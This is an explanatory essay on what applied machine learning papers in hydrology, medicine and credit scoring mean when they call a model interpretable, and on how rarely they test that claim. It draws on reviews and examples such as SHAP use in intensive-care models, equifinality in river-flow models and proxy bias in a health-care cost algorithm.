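# What applied machine learning papers mean when they claim a model is interpretable

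## The models used in hydrology, medicine and finance, and what interpretable can mean

A machine learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past data to predict something new. Hydrologists use such models to predict how much water a river will carry, medical researchers to estimate which patients are likely to die, and lenders to estimate which borrowers will stop paying. Researchers in all three fields often call their models interpretable, explainable or trustworthy. An interpretability claim is a paper's statement that people can understand its model. Such claims matter because a flood agency, hospital or bank is accountable for what it does with a prediction, and the most accurate models are often ones that nobody can follow by reading them.

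### Three typical claims

Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026), in *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, start from a neural network that predicts river flow in 5,203 basins around the world. The network estimates the flow on a target day from 365 days of data on 14 changing variables, such as rain, temperature, soil moisture and snow, and from 51 fixed properties of the basin, such as slope and land cover. Levinkopf and colleagues regard this network as a black box, so they build a second, simpler model, which they call interpretable, to imitate it during high flows. The simpler model describes each event as a mixture of six concepts, with names like "Delayed Snowmelt", and gives each concept a weight that depends on the basin.

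Their main evidence is a median score of 0.70 on Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), the usual score for river-flow predictions:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (o_t - p_t)^2}{\sum_t (o_t - \bar{o})^2}$$

Here $o_t$ is the observed flow at time $t$, $p_t$ is the predicted flow and $\bar{o}$ is the average observed flow. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Levinkopf and colleagues trained the imitation to match the original network, and they calculated the 0.70 using the network's prediction in place of the observed flow. The score therefore measures how closely the imitation matches the network, not how well either model predicts the river. In half of the basins, the imitation missed 30% or more of the variation in the network's output.

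In the medical example, *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026) use the records of 51,598 people to estimate the probability that an intensive care patient will die before leaving hospital. The inputs are age, sex, the ratio of heart rate to blood pressure, and six vital signs from the first 24 hours, each summarized by six numbers such as the average and the lowest value. Given one patient who died and one who survived, their best model assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time. Karim and colleagues call their approach interpretable because the inputs are few and routine, and because they apply SHAP, a method that gives each input a number, called an attribution, for its contribution to a prediction.

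Other medical papers make nearly the same claim. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients* presents SHAP as the way to overcome the "black-box" limitation of the same type of model, and *Development and external validation of an explainable machine learning model* puts the SHAP results into a web tool for use at the bedside.

In finance, *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) presents an "explainable and auditable" system for judging loans. Its default model uses 18 facts about the loan and the applicant, including income, debt-to-income ratio, interest rate and recent missed payments, to estimate the probability of default. SHAP again supplies the explanations. Tiwari tested them by checking whether the inputs kept the same order of importance from one year's borrowers to the next. The order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.996 between 2017 and 2018.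 This is good evidence of stability but weak evidence of anything else. The same trained model produced both rankings, so a large change would have been surprising unless the borrowers had changed a great deal, and a method can be wrong about a model in the same way in both years.

### What is inside the models

Logistic regression is the standard method in credit scoring. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, write it as

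$$\ln\left(\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability of default, the $x$'s are the inputs and the $\beta$'s are the weights. If $x_j$ rises by one unit and nothing else changes, the odds of default multiply by $e^{\beta_j}$. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, and it does so for every applicant, whatever their other circumstances.

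Karim and colleagues and Tiwari both chose XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the average breathing rate above 22?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left, and adds up their numbers. The intensive-care model has 300 trees, each up to five questions deep, so a single prediction can involve 1,500 questions. Anyone can read one tree, but Schwartz and colleagues explain that an input may appear in many trees, combined with different inputs, so no single weight sums up its effect.

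The river-flow network is an LSTM, or long short-term memory network. It works through the year one day at a time, combining each day's weather with a memory carried over from the day before. Adjustable gates set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. In the network that Levinkopf and colleagues studied, each step produces a hidden state, which is a list of 256 numbers, and the flow prediction comes from the last day's list. None of the 256 numbers has a label, and training gave them whatever values made the predictions good.

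LSTMs have become the dominant approach in regional river-flow modelling, but physical insight remains hard to extract from them, according to *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025). Hydrologists also have an older family of process-based models, built from equations for how rain fills the soil, evaporates and drains to the river. These usually predict less well, but *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) presents one that matches deep-learning accuracy on three continents.

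### Several ideas under one word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the machine learning literature and concluded that researchers used "interpretable" in different senses. Some meant transparency, which is when a person can see how the model works. Others meant a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

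Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to its training. A model is transparent as a whole if a person could work through every step from the inputs and weights to the prediction in a reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning. Its training is transparent if people understand how the fitting procedure behaves, for instance, that it always reaches the same solution. A logistic regression with 5,000 inputs has transparent training even though it is too big for a person to work through. Lipton denies that linear models and decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a big enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

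Even the weights in a linear model can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The weight describes the effect of vaccination in this formula, given the other inputs, and a reader who ignores those inputs will misinterpret it.

By these distinctions, the intensive-care model as a whole is not transparent, because nobody can work through 300 trees in reasonable time. Its inputs are domain-grounded, meaning that specialists already know and can name them, but the way the trees combine them has no plain description. The only remaining basis for calling the model interpretable is SHAP, which is post-hoc. Lipton does not dismiss post-hoc explanations, since they are the only kind people can give of themselves. A doctor can justify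 a diagnosis although nobody has traced it through the doctor's brain, and the process that produced the justification may differ from the one that produced the diagnosis.

Trust is the usual reason for wanting interpretability, but the term is just as vague. If trust means confidence that a model predicts well, accuracy figures are enough and interpretability adds nothing. A model that users rely on or feel good about is trusted, but it is trustworthy only if it deserves to be relied on for a stated use.

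*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible tests of an interpretability claim into three levels.

- **Real users on real tasks.** Doctors diagnose patients with the explanations in front of them, and the experimenter measures whether they catch more errors. This is the most expensive test and the most direct.
- **People on simplified tasks.** Volunteers see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would alter it.
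- **No people.** The researcher measures a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of inputs or the depth of a tree.

Evaluation without human subjects depends on the other two levels, because a short decision tree is evidence that people can understand a model only after someone has shown that people understand short trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a paper's claim should match its test, so a paper that claims its model helps doctors should include doctors in its experiment.

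By that rule, the three opening claims say more than their evidence shows. All the tests that Karim and colleagues describe are computations on patient records. Tiwari tested the software's components but did not measure whether loan officers decide better with them. Levinkopf and colleagues come closer to meeting the rule, because a hydrologist among them assessed the explanations against professional practice. However, she also helped to develop the method, and the figure of 0.70 does not come from a test with people.

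### The model and the world

An explanation of a flood prediction can address why the network predicted a flood or why the river flooded. The first question is about the internal steps by which the model turns inputs into an output, and the second is about the physical process that produces the flood. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call these two aims model audit and scientific inference, and criticize research on interpretability for often conflating them.

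Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know how language and maths skills are related. She fits a linear model that predicts a student's maths grade as 10.46 plus 0.77 for each point by which the student's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. The 0.77 describes the model and also estimates something about students. She then fits a three-layer neural network to all the attributes in the data, which cuts the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. The network's weights still describe the model, but no single weight corresponds to anything about students. Freiesleben and colleagues think she can still learn about students by querying the network as a whole in carefully chosen ways. She will learn only about associations unless she makes further assumptions about causes.

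It is easy to miss when a paper moves from explaining a model to explaining what it models. Levinkopf and colleagues write that their concepts suffice to reconstruct "flood dynamics", but the concepts reconstruct a network's predictions. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) moves within a single sentence from the explainability of a model to insight into how rain becomes runoff. That step may be justified, but it needs its own argument. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, identify two places where it can fail: the explanation may describe the model badly, and the model may describe the data badly. Even if both descriptions are accurate, the explanation may reveal only a correlation, and establishing a cause takes an experiment or a causal argument.

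*HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physics tests for water models, ran a flood-forecasting LSTM with public weights on artificial weather. Eleven of the 37 tests applied, because the LSTM reports only river flow. It passed when the answer followed from its day-by-day structure or from an ordinary climate, and failed every time the inputs fell outside the range of its training data. After two simulated years without rain, the model still predicted a steady minimum flow. The setup treated the model as an average basin and left out parts of the real forecasting system, so the results don't show how accurate its everyday forecasts are. But someone who had worked out every step inside the network would have learned, among other things, a false rule about how rivers behave in a drought.

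The word "mechanistic" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Hydrologists call a model mechanistic when its equations represent physical processes, and Freiesleben and colleagues use the word in the same way for Newton's equations for two bodies. For neural network researchers, understanding a network mechanistically means knowing its internal steps well enough to predict what changing one of them will do. The chapter on mechanistic interpretability in Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), accordingly covers circuits inside a network and interventions, which are deliberate changes made to see what they cause. A researcher can know this about a network without knowing whether its steps correspond to anything in a river. "Interpretable" is similarly ambiguous in hydrology, where *Leveraging Exogenous Signals for Hydrology Time Series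 Forecasting* (2025) applies it to internal quantities that represent soil moisture or baseflow, the slow supply of water to a river from the ground.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also fail to describe the model itself. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. In applied papers those people are usually experts, and a plausible explanation is one that fits what they expect. In the paper's example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with no explanation than with one that sounds right but has little to do with how the model reached its output.

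Asking experts whether an explanation looks right cannot establish that it is faithful to the model, because experts who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting did not show which words the model had used. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues for readable models over post-hoc explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is also a claim to verify.

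Faithfulness comes in degrees, and the 0.70 for the flood imitation measures one aspect of it, agreement in outputs. Inferring that the models also reason alike requires the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not defend, that two models make the same predictions only if they work in the same way. Hydrologists have good reason to doubt this, because models with different internal structures can fit the same data equally well, which they call equifinality.

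### What a complete claim contains

Lipton asks that papers calling a model interpretable define the term and, if they rely on post-hoc explanations, state what the explanations are for and give evidence that they serve that purpose. Murdoch and colleagues add the audience, since a patient, a doctor and a statistician may want different things from the same model. Doshi-Velez and Kim add the time available, which is shorter for a bedside decision than for a scientific study. A complete claim therefore states who understands the model, what they understand about it, what they will use that understanding for, and what evidence supports the claim.

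A complete claim about the intensive-care model might read: "Intensive-care doctors can tell from the SHAP chart which vital signs raised the model's estimate for a patient, and they use this to spot estimates that rest on a faulty reading, as a trial with 40 doctors showed." The trial is invented, and without it the claim is a reasonable hypothesis. A claim about explanations for rejected loan applicants would have to be different. According to the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an applicant may want an explanation that helps them make a stronger next application or gives them grounds for contesting the decision, and a stable ranking of inputs across thousands of borrowers does neither.

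In applied papers, "interpretable" usually means one of six things: the inputs are familiar quantities; the model is small enough to read; a method calculates each input's contribution; the model highlights evidence for its output or generates a written explanation; the model's structure follows domain theory; or researchers have decoded its internal states.

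## How often papers claim interpretability and how rarely they test it

The flood, intensive-care and loan papers claim more than they test, which is not unusual. Several reviews have measured what share of papers check their explanations, and their figures range from 0% to 100%. The figures differ mostly because the reviews include different papers and accept different things as a test.

### Papers that apply an explanation method

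*What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) comes closest to measuring how often applied papers claim explainability without testing it. Mainali and Weber searched Scopus, a large publication database, for papers from 2016 to 2022 that apply a model to a practical problem and call it explainable because they ran SHAP or LIME on it. LIME is an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single prediction. Of the 187 papers they kept, 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanation method at all.

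Mainali and Weber counted any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the quality of the explanations as an evaluation, even a case study. A stability check like Tiwari's would probably have counted, so the share of papers without a *good* test must be higher than 81%.

Of the 187 papers, 49 proposed a new explanation method. People who propose a method have a reason to show that it works, and 16 of these papers did so. The other 138 papers used existing methods (SHAP, LIME or both), and only 19 of them (14%) ran any evaluation. Six of those 19 did it by comparing explanation methods with each other, which cannot show that any of them is right.

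The review covers only open-access articles, a restriction that cut the initial 487 records to 286, and it doesn't separate the papers by field. One person read and classified the full texts. A second reader would probably have classified some papers differently, but a great many classifications would have to be wrong for the 81% to fall below half.

A more serious objection is that an application paper shouldn't have to test SHAP again, just as a hospital doesn't re-validate its thermometers before each study. Mainali and Weber reply that attribution methods vary a good deal in quality, and that an explanation that is good for one user and task may be poor for another. The objection would hold if someone had already tested the method on a similar model, with similar data and for the same purpose, because the paper could then cite that test.

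### Papers that invent explanation methods

Researchers who develop explanation methods test them more often. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced such a method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 58% tested the method numerically, while 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that look reasonable. The anecdotal share fell over the period.

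A newer count, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar figure. It covered 617 papers on explainability from recent meetings of the three main machine learning conferences. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness, and only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability.

These percentages come from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 70% and 96%. An error rate of that size matters little for the 77%, but an 11% figure could shift a lot if the model often answered "yes" by mistake. Because the questions were about claims, the 56% includes bad faithfulness tests as well as good ones.

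Even so, more than half of the papers in the conference samples report a test, compared with 14% of the applied papers, which use SHAP or LIME off the shelf, although the applied papers had an easier standard to meet.

A paper can also count as testing interpretability without testing faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues sorted the numerical tests by the property they measure. The two properties measured most often were plausibility, which they call coherence, and agreement between the explanation's output and the model's. Faithfulness was measured less often. Seventy-three papers measured only one property, often plausibility.

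### Tests with people

The most quoted figure is also the least reliable. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus. They then searched these for phrases that suggest tests with people, which left 253 papers. After discarding 16 as off topic, they read the remaining 237 and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

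This figure is probably too low, because the second search covered only titles and abstracts. It required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would miss an abstract that mentions a "user study" and uses none of the listed phrases. It would also miss one that describes how twelve radiologists read scans with and without the explanations. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers to count how many it missed.

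Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But other reviews have found rates above 7%. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 22% of their papers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues in 11%. Papers at selective conferences may well differ from the rest of the literature, so neither figure can be used to correct the 0.7%. Together, the reviews suggest that between one paper in a hundred and one in five tests its explanations on people, depending on which papers are sampled.

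Of the 237 papers that used such a phrase, only 54% tested their explanations on people. Some of the others compared their results with labels that people had produced earlier, and some argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test.

Studies that did involve people often recruited too few or the wrong ones. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many participants they had. Many recruited students to stand in for doctors, pilots or security experts, while others relied on two or three specialists. Many simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable. Tests with experts in a real application are even rarer. In the sample that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers.

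Not every paper needs a human study. Suh and colleagues concede that when researchers use an explanation to discover a scientific principle, specialists can check the principle directly. For example, a hydrologist who claims to have learned something about snowmelt from a network needs evidence about snow, which a user survey would not provide.

### Hydrology, medicine and finance

Medicine has by far the most reviews, and they show that many medical papers make no claim to explain anything. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) found that 16 of 169 studies reported an approach to explainability. The figure was 40 of 213 in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026), and about a third in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (2026), where 21 of the 22 studies with explanations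 used SHAP. Untested claims are common among papers that offer explanations, but in some specialties those papers are a minority.

The closest review for models like the intensive-care one is Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*. It covers 76 studies that applied post-hoc explanations to tables of patient data. Of these, 63 used SHAP, seldom with a stated reason. SHAP and LIME both depend on settings that the researcher chooses, but only one study reported them. Caterson and colleagues also found that SHAP often ranked inputs differently from an older method, and that few researchers commented on the difference.

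Six of the 76 studies explained their model by training a simpler one to imitate it, as Levinkopf and colleagues did for floods. Only one of the six measured how closely the imitation matched the original, and the scores were 0.68 and 0.57 for two models, where 1 is a perfect match. Another trained a decision tree to imitate a dementia model. It did not report how well the tree matched the model, but used the tree to state that a person who cannot identify all three animals in a questionnaire has a 95% chance of developing dementia. The problem extended beyond this study, since most of the 76 emphasized explanations as a route to causal reasoning.

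In medical imaging, the usual explanation is a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies. In 56 of them, researchers checked whether the highlighted area made anatomical sense, mostly by eye. None met the review's strict definition of a faithfulness test, although eight analysed their explanations numerically. One study measured whether clinicians trusted the explanations. Clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations in 28 studies, which is a better record than in older work. *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) found an evaluation with end users in only 3 of 68 studies.

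The 100% figure also comes from medicine. In *A Systematic Map of Interpretability in Medicine*, Hakkoum, Abnane and Idri (2022) classified all 179 papers they reviewed as evaluating an interpretability technique, and took this as a sign of a mature field. But they had selected the papers using a quality score that depended partly on whether a paper presented empirical evidence about interpretability, and they acknowledge that most papers needed an evaluation to be included. About three quarters of the evaluations used historical data, most of the others were case studies with data from hospitals or clinics, and one used a survey.

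*A Review of XAI Methods Applications in Forecasting Runoff and Water Level* (Bramm, Matrenin and Khalyasmaa, 2025) covers 83 hydrology studies. Of these, 29 used post-hoc methods such as SHAP, 31 built the explanation into the model and 23 did both. The built-in kind was mainly attention, a component that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. The review does not compare the studies on interpretability because they do not consistently report any standard score for it. It also cannot show how often hydrologists fail to test interpretability, because its abstract says it selected papers with a quantitative assessment of it, while its methods section requires such measures only "if available".

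We found no comparable count for finance, though one may exist. Some of the 187 papers in Mainali and Weber's sample may concern credit, but the published breakdown does not show how many.

| Field | Review | Papers | Explanation methods | Tests of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrology | Bramm and colleagues | 83 | 29 post-hoc, 31 built-in, 23 both | No count found |
| Medicine, patient records | Caterson and colleagues | 76 | SHAP in 63 | 1 of 6 imitation models checked for fit |
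| Medicine, dental images | Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 | Mostly heatmaps | 56 plausibility, 0 faithfulness, 1 trust |
| Finance | None found | – | – | – |

### Why the habit persists

The best-documented reason is convenience. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods why they had chosen those methods. Respondents could give several reasons. Eighteen said the method was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 said rigorous research supported it. About 71% of respondents were academics, so the survey provides little evidence about banks or hospitals.

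Their checks were informal. Fifteen compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 12 used a numerical measure and 4 ran a user study. Eight did not check correctness, and five of those expected the explanations to be correct because they matched their existing beliefs. Yet most respondents were satisfied. Fifteen said the explanations had helped significantly, 11 said moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all. People with good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and earlier research had found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Still, the answers suggest that few people feel an urgent need for a test because they have no reason to doubt an explanation that looks right and seems to help.

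Custom also plays a part, and some of it is set out in published guides. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026), a guide for medical researchers, recommends choosing the best model and then interpreting it with SHAP, LIME or similar methods. It suggests adding further explanation methods to confirm that the result is robust. But agreement between methods is weak evidence of robustness, because they may share the same flaw. Caterson and colleagues make this point about a study that treated the similarity of its SHAP and LIME results as a sign of stability. They note that software often calculates SHAP values with a version of LIME.

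Researchers who want to test their explanations have no agreed way to do it. *Unifying VXAI* (2026), a systematic review of evaluation methods, reports no standard protocols or consensus on measures. In the survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for authors in response. But missing standards can't fully explain why so many papers include no check. One simple check is to change an input that the explanation ranks highly and see whether the prediction changes, which requires little more than the model and data the researcher already has.

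The remaining explanations are conjecture. Reviewers may routinely ask for a SHAP chart without asking whether it is correct, and "explainable" in a title may help a paper get published. User studies are slow and expensive, which probably discourages machine learning researchers, but Moshkovitz and colleagues offer this only as an anecdotal impression. Regulation looks like a minor motive in their survey, where 3 of the 34 respondents named compliance as a goal, although bank employees might answer very differently. None of these reviews examined referee reports, but some journals publish them with the papers, so someone could check how often reviewers asked for the chart.

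## Interpretable because the inputs are familiar quantities

The simplest interpretability claim is about what goes into the model. Karim and colleagues make it when they call their intensive-care model interpretable partly because it needs only a few routine measurements. The reasoning behind the claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Specialists understand each input.
2. The model uses only those inputs.
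3. Therefore, specialists understand the model.

Specialists can be familiar with every input to a model and still not understand the model, because a list of inputs doesn't show how the model combines them. A doctor may know that a model uses age and blood pressure without knowing how much each one matters, or whether low blood pressure raises the estimate more for old patients than for young ones. The argument also requires that specialists know how the model combines its inputs, and familiar inputs are no evidence that they do.

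### Two models that fit the same record

Suppose a hydrologist has years of daily records for one river. They give the rainfall $R$ in millimetres, the soil wetness $W$ from 0 (dry) to 1 (saturated), and the river's flow $Q$, expressed as millimetres of water spread over the basin. In these records, wetness always happens to equal rainfall divided by 100, so a day with 50 mm of rain has a wetness of 0.5. Two models are on offer:

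$$\text{Model A: } Q = 0.6R \qquad\qquad \text{Model B: } Q = 60W$$

Since $W = R/100$ on every recorded day, $60W$ equals $0.6R$. The models make identical predictions for the whole record, so they get the same score on any measure of accuracy.

Then 50 mm of rain falls on dry soil, with a wetness of 0.1. Model A predicts a flow of 30 mm and model B predicts 6 mm. The hydrologist understands rainfall and soil wetness perfectly well, and both models have the same past accuracy, but neither fact helps to choose between them. More records of the same kind wouldn't help either. Any blend of the two models,

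$$Q = a \cdot 0.6R + (1-a) \cdot 60W,$$

fits the record equally well, whatever the value of $a$. An even blend ($a = 0.5$) predicts 18 mm for the storm on dry soil. This is equifinality in its simplest form.

In this example, anyone can see which model they have by reading the formula. If the model were made of hundreds of decision trees, they would have to run it for a storm on dry soil and look at its prediction. They would still need data from a real storm on dry soil to learn how the river behaves.

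Real inputs rarely match this exactly, and a few dry-soil storms in the record would be enough to distinguish A from B. But if such storms are rare, they barely affect an average score, so a model can predict them badly and still look accurate overall.

### Winter floods in the UK

Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, encountered the same problem in real data. They estimated the size of winter floods in 134 UK river basins that people have altered little. Their models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. They trained the models on floods from 1969 to 2010 and tested them on floods in the same basins from 2011 to 2021.

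Ford and colleagues did not supply all the inputs at once. They added them in six groups:

1. the basin's latitude and longitude;
2. the weather pattern on the day of the flood, from a Met Office list of 30 types;
3. the weather patterns on the three days before;
4. fixed properties of the basin, such as its area, highest point and aridity (potential evaporation divided by rainfall);
5. rain, temperature and potential evaporation on the day;
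6. total rain over the preceding one to three days.

For a seventh model, they dropped the coordinates and weather patterns, then removed inputs that the remaining ones could largely predict.

The UK-wide model had an $R^2$, calculated with the same formula as NSE, of 0.66 with latitude and longitude alone and 0.84 with all six groups. The seventh model scored 0.83.

A model that has only a basin's coordinates must give the same estimate for every flood there, however much rain fell. It can still score 0.66 because typical floods differ greatly from one basin to the next, and the coordinates identify the basin. One of the paper's reviewers compared them to an address. In their published response to the reviewers, Ford and colleagues agree that the coordinates act as proxies. A proxy is an input that predicts well because it stands in for something unmeasured that affects the outcome, which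 here would be the basin's climate, terrain and soil. The coordinates are useful for predicting next winter's floods in the same basin, but much less useful if the climate changes, because they stay the same when rainfall shifts.

Whether latitude is important depends on how researchers measure importance. Latitude predicted well alone, but when Ford and colleagues removed the coordinates from the full model, the score hardly changed. The same reviewer found it odd that SHAP had not ranked the coordinates among the most important inputs, given how well they predicted by themselves. These results are compatible because an input can predict well alone but add little to a model whose other inputs carry the same information.

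The unchanged score shows that the model can do without coordinates. Ford and colleagues also take it as evidence that the model's performance comes from physically meaningful variables and not from spatial proxies, which goes too far. Aridity, the top-ranked input in the final UK model, is fixed for each basin just as the coordinates are, so the forest may be using it partly to identify where a basin is. They note that aridity captures broad regional differences that the coordinates may have represented earlier.

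Removing overlapping inputs has a similar side effect. If the hydrologist with models A and B had deleted either rainfall or soil wetness as a duplicate, the other would have looked like the only driver of the river's flow. Ford and colleagues gave priority to keeping physically interpretable inputs, which is sensible, but it means their own judgement partly determined which inputs could appear in the final ranking.

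Even the direction of an effect can change. Before the revision, the models associated drier basins with larger floods, but the published UK model associates them with smaller floods, as hydrologists would expect. The revision changed several things, including the set of inputs, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. A hydrologist who knew only that aridity was an input could not have known whether it raised or lowered the flood estimate.

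The rankings also varied by region. In the UK-wide model, aridity came first, followed by rain on the day and rain on the day before. In central, eastern and south-eastern England, fixed properties such as area, elevation and the share of flow that comes from groundwater ranked higher. A plausible physical reason is that chalk and other permeable ground in these regions stores water and releases it slowly. But the model for central and eastern England had an $R^2$ of only 0.33, so its ranking is weak evidence about rivers. Each region's final model also had a slightly different set of inputs, which alone could change the ranking.

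The weather patterns are familiar to experts but helped less than they might expect. Adding them generally did not improve the estimates of flood size, and in some regions made them worse. Forecasters already use these patterns in tools for assessing flood risk, and one type of low-pressure system was present on 19% of flood days. The patterns might still help to predict whether a flood will happen, which the data could not test because they contained only floods.

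Emma Ford, the lead author, describes the wider problem in *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, a post on a European Geosciences Union blog. Early in her doctorate, she noticed that the "most important" inputs could change when she altered the model's set-up, added inputs, changed the spatial scale or used a different explanation method. She concludes that a highly ranked input may represent a physical process, but may also be a proxy or a shortcut (a pattern that predicts the outcome in the available data but fails when conditions change). Readers cannot tell which of these it is from the input's name.

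### Proxies in medicine and credit

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Its inputs are ordinary facts from insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs. Race is not an input. The algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost the following year, and health systems treat this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needs.

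Cost is a convenient stand-in for need. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explains that cost summarizes many health needs in one number, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. The algorithm also predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs.

At the score where the health system automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

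The algorithm's main fault was the quantity it predicted, although its inputs also included past costs. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this by training new algorithms in the same way to predict different outcomes, again without using race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

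A doctor who checked only the inputs could easily have approved this algorithm, because they were all familiar and race was not among them. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health, drawn from diagnoses, laboratory tests and vital signs. An audit should therefore check the outcome a model predicts as well as its inputs, since a familiar outcome can be equally misleading.

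The interest rate is one of the 18 inputs to Tiwari's loan model, and every loan officer knows what it means. A high rate can cause default by making the loan harder to repay. But the rate is probably also a proxy for the lender's earlier judgement, because lenders usually charge higher rates to applicants they already consider risky. That judgement may rest on facts that the model never receives.

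The difference matters when someone acts on the prediction. On a three-year loan of $10,000, cutting the rate from 18% to 9% lowers the monthly payment from about $362 to $318. A loan officer might enter the lower rate and see the model's estimated probability of default drop sharply. The real risk should drop too if high rates predict default mainly because they burden borrowers. But if they predict it mainly because lenders charge more to applicants they already consider risky, the applicant is almost as risky as before, and the lender earns less interest to cover a loss. Knowing what an interest rate is does not help the loan officer tell which explanation is right.

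### When specialists do not understand the inputs

The first premise can also fail. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) argues that models are only as interpretable as their inputs, which machine learning researchers call features. It reviews 106 papers that discuss interpretable features and finds that only 30 define the idea, even briefly, or give a way to measure it. In some papers, "interpretable" meant only that a person had chosen the feature. Only one paper measured interpretability by testing users, who had to calculate a feature's value from its definition.

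Zytek and colleagues also draw on their own projects in five fields. In one project, social workers used a model that scores reports of possible child abuse from 1 to 20. It was a type of linear regression with more than 400 inputs, all selected by people and described in ordinary language. Most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from the inputs, not from the type of model or explanation.

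One expert noticed that the model reduced a child's estimated risk when both parents' dates of birth were missing, and could not imagine why missing dates would protect a child from abuse. Zytek and colleagues therefore distinguish three properties of an input. It is understandable if it refers to something users can reason about, predictive if it correlates with the outcome, and meaningful if users have reason to believe it is related to the outcome. The missing dates were understandable, and the model used them as if they were predictive, but they were not meaningful to this expert. They may reflect an agency's record-keeping more than anything about the family, though this is a guess.

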